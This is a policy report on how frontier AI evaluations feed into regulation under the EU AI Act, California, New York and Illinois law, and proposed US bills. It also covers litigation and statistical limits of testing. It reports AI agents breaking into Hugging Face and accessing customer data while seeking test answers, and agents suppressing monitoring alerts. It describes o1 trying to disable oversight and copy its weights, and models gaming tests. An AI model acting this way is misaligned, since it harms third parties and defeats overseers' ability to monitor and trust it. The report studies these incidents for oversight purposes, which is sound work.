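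Article 55 of the AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that summer, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

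Under the safety and security chapter, the developer first writes a framework that describes levels of model ability and its criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk. It then identifies the systemic risks that could arise from each model. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The developer must then test the model, putting about as much effort into drawing out its abilities as a realistic attacker would and guarding against the model underperforming on purpose. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed or it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The requirement for outside evaluators comes only from the Code. CSIS notes that the Act does not mandate third-party evaluation, which was controversial in Europe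 too.

Under the Code, the developer has to compare the results with criteria it wrote itself, allowing a safety margin for whatever the tests may have missed. It can go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report to the EU AI Office. The report describes the tests and their results, gives the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and states the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. The developer must submit it by the time the model goes on the market, although a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. The developer does not have to wait for approval, so the AI Office may not read the evidence until after the release.

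### What the AI Office can do with the results

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that this delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models.

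The Commission would normally begin by requesting documents under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92. It can appoint independent experts to run the tests and demand technical access, including to source code. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, Article 93 lets it require the developer to reduce the risk, and it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

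A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

The AI Office first used these powers on 24 August. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reports that the office sent requests for information to more than 30 companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in the EU, says the AI Office had been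 very cooperative until then and now expects companies to have their documents ready.

The AI Office has little capacity to test models itself. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Lawfare, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The AI Office can also draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A thorough test of one model can take weeks, so the AI Office will probably have to rely on developers' reports for most models and test only a few itself.

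The EU also depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they set capability thresholds, test for them, apply safeguards, use outside assessors and protect unreleased weights. The framework must also explain how the company reviews the test results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally. The state does not prescribe the thresholds or the tests.

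The company must then comply with its own framework, which gives legal force to promises that developers used to make voluntarily. If a framework commits the company to testing every new model for help with biological weapons and the company skips the test, California's attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

California requires a large developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. An ordinary system card can serve as the report. Similar duties under the EU AI Act require disclosure to regulators rather than the public (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The AI Office gets more detail than California's public summaries contain, but outsiders mostly cannot see it,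 whereas they can compare the summaries with other evidence. Developers can redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from what they publish in California, but must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape control. The cyber part of this definition seems to exclude attacks in which a criminal directs the model at each step, although such misuse was a large part of federal officials' concern about Fable 5.

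The definition excludes risk from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. This limits arguments from marginal risk. A developer can point to a textbook that contains its model's answer, but the exception doesn't apply merely because a competitor's model gives the same answer.

A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. The state can therefore learn about a model the public doesn't know about, but the law does not say what the office should do if a summary reports a serious risk.

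Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or a model escapes control, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The break-in at Hugging Face may not qualify, because nobody died and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' conduct counted as deceiving the company, and the law excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

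A month after that incident, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it in November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, 2026, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*).

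### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in 2025. That version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model if they had determined that it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with California's law. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

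New York still goes further than California by requiring developers to report incidents within 72 hours and by letting a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write detailed rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). That office could make the general duty to describe assessments more specific without new legislation.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It copies most of California's duties and adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which no other American law requires. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explain any material deviation, and examine the company's internal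 controls. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audits begin in 2028, and Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of qualified auditors, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done an audit.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
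| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Main reader of the results | AI Office | Public | Public | Public, and an auditor |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Power to test or recall a model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

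### When does a bad result stop a release?

A developer's tests might show that its new model can break into well-defended systems unaided, and that users can easily get past the safeguards. In the EU, a developer that follows the Code could not release the model unless it still judged the risk acceptable under its own criteria. If it released the model anyway, the AI Office could run its own tests and have the model withdrawn.

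In California, whether a company may release a model after a bad evaluation result depends on the company's own framework. If the company has committed in its framework not to release such a model without effective safeguards, doing so would break the law. A company that has only promised to weigh all the evidence could release the model, publish the bad result and comply fully. The same applies in New York and Illinois. The Illinois auditor would check whether the company had kept to its framework but could not replace a weak threshold with a better one.

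A company can also change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause in February 2026 would be lawful under this rule, as long as it published its justification in time. The laws do little to stop a company from openly withdrawing a commitment, though they make it harder to break one without anyone noticing.

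Large penalties for violating their own frameworks could lead companies to write weaker ones, since the safest way to avoid a penalty is to promise little. A company cannot easily violate a commitment to keep risks "acceptable" if it never defines the word. The penalties in the state laws are probably too small to have much of this effect. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit may matter more.

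### How OpenAI meets both regimes

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both the framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the one that the EU Code requires. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for the company's own approach, and the new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific legal duties.

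OpenAI's legal framework sorts abilities into three tiers. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Tier 2 closely matches the High threshold of the Preparedness Framework and Tier 3 matches Critical, so the same test results can support a classification under both. OpenAI has kept essentially the same ability thresholds even though the legal framework covers much smaller disasters. Like SB 53, it starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties.

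OpenAI's tests before a release work much as they do under its Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI finds the remaining risk acceptable, it documents its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which that conclusion might fail. The result is a single report, which the EU calls a Safety and Security Model Report and California calls a transparency report. OpenAI considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models in the EU. It can skip the update if, for instance, the model's abilities have not materially changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month.

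OpenAI OpCo LLC is legally responsible for compliance in California. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the Code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

EU rules have also led OpenAI to list harmful manipulation as a risk, after it had dropped the similar risk of persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. The Code requires signatories to consider harmful manipulation, but OpenAI has set no tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better against influence operations than testing beforehand. That may well be right, since the harm depends on how many people use a model for propaganda and who reads it. Still, the example shows that developers can be legally required to assess a risk without having a good test for it.

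The new framework omits the Preparedness Framework's guidance to halt development of a Critical model that lacks adequate safeguards. Because the new framework is OpenAI's official one under SB 53, the company's legal duty to follow its own framework probably does not cover that guidance. If so, OpenAI's partial pause over Astra in August was a matter of company policy. A materially false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still break the law, whichever document it appeared in.

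### Is disclosure enough?

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, examines how California should implement SB 53 a year after its passage. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which legislators may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, but may leave society unprepared for serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that legislators can use in later laws. The idea of trusting developers to manage risks while checking their claims comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill.

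The Carnegie report judges SB 53 a critical first step. During the law's first year, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, so risks that had been hypothetical became documented. The report concludes that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The state also has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in these decisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the state office that receives incident reports.

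According to its summary, this approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 gives them few ways to do so. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries of internal assessments, but it has no power to test a model or order an outside evaluation. Verification depends mostly on whistleblowers, whom the law protects from retaliation, and on the attorney general, who can sue over a false statement but first needs a reason to suspect one. The public has even less information, since the first official summary of incidents is not due until January 2027.

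Critics doubt that such a system can deal with catastrophic risk. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured SB 53 against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois audit with earlier laws that rely on developer-written documents and self-reported compliance. A company could satisfy SB 53 by running an easy test and truthfully reporting the reassuring result. Readers of the summary might not be able to tell that the testers had used poor scaffolding or stopped after a day.

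Supporters reply that nobody yet knows enough to write better rules. John Bailey argues in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that a narrow law leaves room for experiment and gives the state data about new risks. The field's immaturity supports them. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk-management standards predate frontier models. If California had written the best hacking benchmark of 2025 into law, developers might all be reporting perfect scores on it by now.

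Disclosure can also let others check a developer's results later. OpenAI had published its results on Astra's behaviour, so readers could see in September that the AI Security Institute's own simulations suggested the opposite.

The immaturity of evaluation science is a strong argument against a fixed pass mark but a much weaker one against independent checking. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described, and whether its published summary matches the full results, even if no one has agreed on the best test. Illinois will require roughly this kind of audit from 2028. California legislators added a similar requirement for third-party review to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, according to CSIS, and New York dropped one from its own bill after fierce opposition.

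In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a draft Great American AI Act that would make the three states' approach national law and override other state rules. Under the draft, CAISI would license independent organisations to audit large developers (Dunne, 2026, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*). This would give verification a bigger role than it has in California, but developers nationwide would depend on one federal agency's judgement of who is fit to audit them.

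## How do test results reach legislators, courts and other agencies?

Most people who write or enforce rules about AI never run a test or read a full set of results. A senator may learn of a finding from a briefing, a judge from a complaint, and an official at another agency from a warning, each in a version that someone else has selected. In 2026, they often heard about an accident during a test rather than a score.

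### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit in 2023 commissioned a shared review of the evidence, now called the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers review published research and do not run their own tests. They also do not recommend policies, so governments that disagree about regulation can use the same text.

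The 2026 edition warns of an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. It also says reliable testing has become harder, partly because models more often recognise when they are being tested or exploit loopholes in the tests.

Bengio's team published the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025 and the second shortly before the New Delhi summit a year later. The report's influence is easier to see in the terms used in policy debates than in particular decisions. The Carnegie Endowment explains California's SB 53 in terms of the "evidence dilemma", which appeared in the first edition. The Center for American Progress borrows the second edition's division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as mass job losses.

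A yearly review also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so a legislator who relied on it that summer would have missed the model that prompted Executive Order 14409.

### What can Congress find out?

Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information about the White House's voluntary framework, according to the Center for American Progress. The think tank also urged Congress to hold hearings on the export controls against Anthropic and the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. A committee can question officials in public or hear classified evidence in a closed session, so it could examine a threshold that the government refuses to publish. Members who lack such access have to legislate on frontier models without knowing how the government judges them. They also lost another source of information when CAISI stopped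 publishing reports in June.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill, proposes a secure federal testing programme whose stated purpose is to provide Congress with the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs for oversight. Under the White House framework, by contrast, results go first to the officials who decide on designation and early access.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

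On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, members of the House announced two bills on frontier AI. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), cited the break-in and the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It said these abilities were so advanced that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut the models down. The office did not mention Anthropic's objection that other models could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5.

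The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, but it would not require any capability evaluation. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding an ability from a monitor. A developer could ask the secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

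Neither of the sponsors' examples fits this power well. The definition of a covered incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a cybersecurity test. The government could reply that an attack on another company's servers falls outside any structured test, but a court might have to settle the point. With Fable 5, researchers had shown what the model could do after a jailbreak, but nobody had reported an incident of the kind the bill lists, so the secretary would have had no clear ground for an order. The printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why it handles testing accidents poorly.

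The bill also defines a "loss-of-control scenario" broadly. The definition includes a model pursuing any goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could describe many ordinary software failures. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that proposals for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Lieu and Moran's bill names the official in charge, so the objections about what would be shut off and when apply to it more strongly.

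### The FRONTIER Act

The second bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the draft Great American AI Act. In the announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), one sponsor, Erin Houchin, cited that week's escape from a developer's testing environment, while the others spoke more generally about growing capabilities. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, later wanted to add rules on containing models because of the incident.

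Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put capability evaluations into federal law. A large developer would have to set risk thresholds, assess each frontier model against them, and explain how it uses the results to decide on release and internal use. California already requires something similar, but under the Act the federal government would also set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report of its assessments and their results by the time it released a model. It could delay publication for a confidential release, such as early access for security firms, if it sent the report to the Commerce Department.

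| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than $100 million in computing costs |
| Capability evaluations | Developers test against their own thresholds, under federal minimum requirements | No requirement |
| Outside checks | Annual audit; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier | Government checks compliance with a shutdown order |
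| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Emergency orders | Commerce secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Homeland security secretary, after a covered incident |
| Highest penalty per day | $10 million per violation | $20 million |

The FRONTIER Act lists loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one is killed or injured, and it has no general exception for tests. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours under the Act, but it may not have had to report it under California's law.

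The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, which would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable" mitigation of catastrophic risk. The bill defines this as mitigation good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh that risk, considering the probability and size of each. In its simplest form, the condition is

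B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss would be $100 million. At 1 in 100, it would be $10 billion. A hacking test can help establish that such a loss is possible, but it does not tell the verifier which probability to use or how large the benefits are. Two competent verifiers could accept the same test results and disagree about whether the risk was acceptable.

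If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the order. The summary calls this the only way federal officials could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A future administration might still use export controls for a different stated reason, such as preventing foreign access.

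The bill would let regulators raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not use an alarming test result to bring a smaller model under the law. States could not easily fill this gap either, because the bill would bar them from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports.

### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page). On 16 September, the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, declined to commit to a vote and said one might not come until next year (Mark, 2026, *No AI regulation until next year*). OpenAI supports the bill's independent reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). The Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was also in committee in late August (PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*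 page). As of 17 September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Unless Congress passes these bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Senators have pursued other versions. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, also wants federal testing. In September the Senate blocked Republican John Kennedy's attempt to use unanimous consent to advance a separate shutdown bill, as The Express Tribune reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate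 over superintelligence risks* (2026).

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used existing laws to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. His lawsuit of 16 November alleges violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a "public nuisance", according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These general laws can apply to a company's testing even when SB 53 does not require it to report an incident.

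In a report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged the basic facts of the break-in and said the models being tested had also compromised parts of its own research systems. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for answers to the test.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments inadequately and misled the public about safety. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. These are the state's claims about OpenAI's admissions, and no court has ruled on them. To assess the difference between the two counts, a court would need to know whether both used the same definition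 of an incident, how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and whether OpenAI had implied that its public list was complete.

OpenAI says that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But in the complaint, Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, citing its report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and its finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

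The case could therefore affect what other developers disclose. If candid reports mainly serve as proof that a company knew about a danger, lawyers will advise developers to test less or write less down. They will advise publishing more if companies are instead held liable for the gap between their private and public results. A ruling that penalized companies for concealing a danger, but not for discovering it, would give developers the better incentive.

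The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). The court could count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost a company of its size far more than $400,000.

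### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has not gone as far as California. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

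A subpoena is a demand for evidence, and the FTC has not announced a finding against either company. It is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which it can use without setting a capability threshold. If a company told customers that its safeguards worked while its own tests showed that they failed, investigators could compare the claim with the test results.

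### The cryptography warning

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which Anthropic published in the summer of 2026, describes two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One is on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other is on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

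Publication let other specialists check the results. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code against a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the keys. The improved attack on AES was more subtle. A computer can check a formal proof of such a result, but human experts still have to check that the proof states the right theorem.

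The companies handled their next findings differently. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered flaws in cryptography that the internet relies on. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They named no affected algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact discovery dates. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which should resist attacks by quantum computers, are unaffected.

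The US government issued two warnings on 2 December about encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. A notice from the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They may have been written with different users in mind. A spy agency can collect encrypted messages now and read them years later, so a weakness that is no use to criminals today could still threaten secrets that must be kept for decades. Officials who saw only one of the warnings could judge the urgency very differently depending on which one it was.

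The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). After a briefing from the United States, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use, but it saw no immediate threat. Outsiders now have more than the companies' word, but they still cannot check the mathematics themselves.

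The case for secrecy is much stronger here than for HAWK, because publishing an attack on cryptography in use could help criminals before anyone had replaced it. Organisations can also act on the warning without knowing what is broken, because they know which standards to adopt. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move to these standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Other organisations lack a way to decide which of their systems to replace first. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to*, reads the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic collapse is imminent.

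The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography work and limit later research to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The joint statement announces no pause and argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

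### How a percentage disappears

The announcement of the Kill Switch Act quotes a supporter as saying that advanced models in controlled tests "tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers". Lieu's office gives no source for this, and the statement does not say how often it happened. The description closely resembles tests that the evaluation group Apollo Research ran on OpenAI's o1 in 2024. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports that the model tried to disable a supposed oversight mechanism in 5% of cases and tried to copy what appeared to be its own weights in 2%.

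Apollo's testers had given o1 a goal, strongly encouraged it to pursue that goal, and placed information in its files suggesting that someone would shut it down or replace it. The supporter's statement mentions that this happened in controlled testing but omits the percentages, the instructions and the name of the model, which was well over a year old when Lieu introduced his bill. A legislator could easily conclude that current models usually behave this way.

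Even with the figure restored, the legislator would need a description of the test to judge how worrying the finding is. A 5% failure rate would be alarming if millions of users regularly created similar conditions, but much less so if those conditions almost never arose outside a laboratory.

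## How much can a test score prove about risk?

A legislator who knows the score, the model and how the test was run still has to work out what the result proves. A model that succeeds at a task can do that task, but one that fails may lack the ability or may only have needed another attempt or a better prompt. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but failures do not set an upper bound.

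In the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one common type. When a project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Treating the 5% as a limit on the model's ability would have understated that ability by a factor of at least 14.

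### What do fifty failures show?

Even with perfect prompts and tools, chance limits what a run of failures can prove. Suppose a model tries an attack 50 times, the attempts are independent, and every one fails. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

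The testers can be fairly confident that the success rate is below about 5.8%, but they cannot conclude that it is zero. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 50 attempts about 60% of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. An attacker who let the same model try 300 times would have about a 95% chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.951. The testers would need about 300 failures in a row to bring the upper bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

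Rates this low occur in practice. In Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. If there were 400 attempts, the success rate was 0.5%. At that rate, a test with only 50 attempts would have about a 78% chance of producing no working exploits.

The calculation also makes the results look more conclusive than they are, because real attempts are rarely independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. If 50 attempts consist of five tries at each of ten tasks, and all five tries at a task always have the same result, they carry no more information than ten independent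 attempts. The upper bound is then about 26%. Repeating a bad prompt 300 times has the same weakness, since all the failures could have a single cause.

### How many people does an uplift study need?

An uplift study compares two groups of people, so chance affects both sides of the comparison. Suppose 10% of people can do a task with the internet alone, and researchers want to know whether a model raises this to 20%. The usual approximation for the number of people in each group is

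n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. With these rates, n ≈ 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196, so the study needs about 200 people per group.

Harder tasks need larger studies. If the success rate without the model is 5% instead of 10%, and the model still doubles it, the same formula gives about 430 people per group. The tasks that matter most for biological weapons are hard for novices, and each participant may need weeks in a laboratory. Most public trials of hands-on laboratory work have therefore been small pilots, often with ten people or fewer.

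### The biological trials of 2025 and 2026

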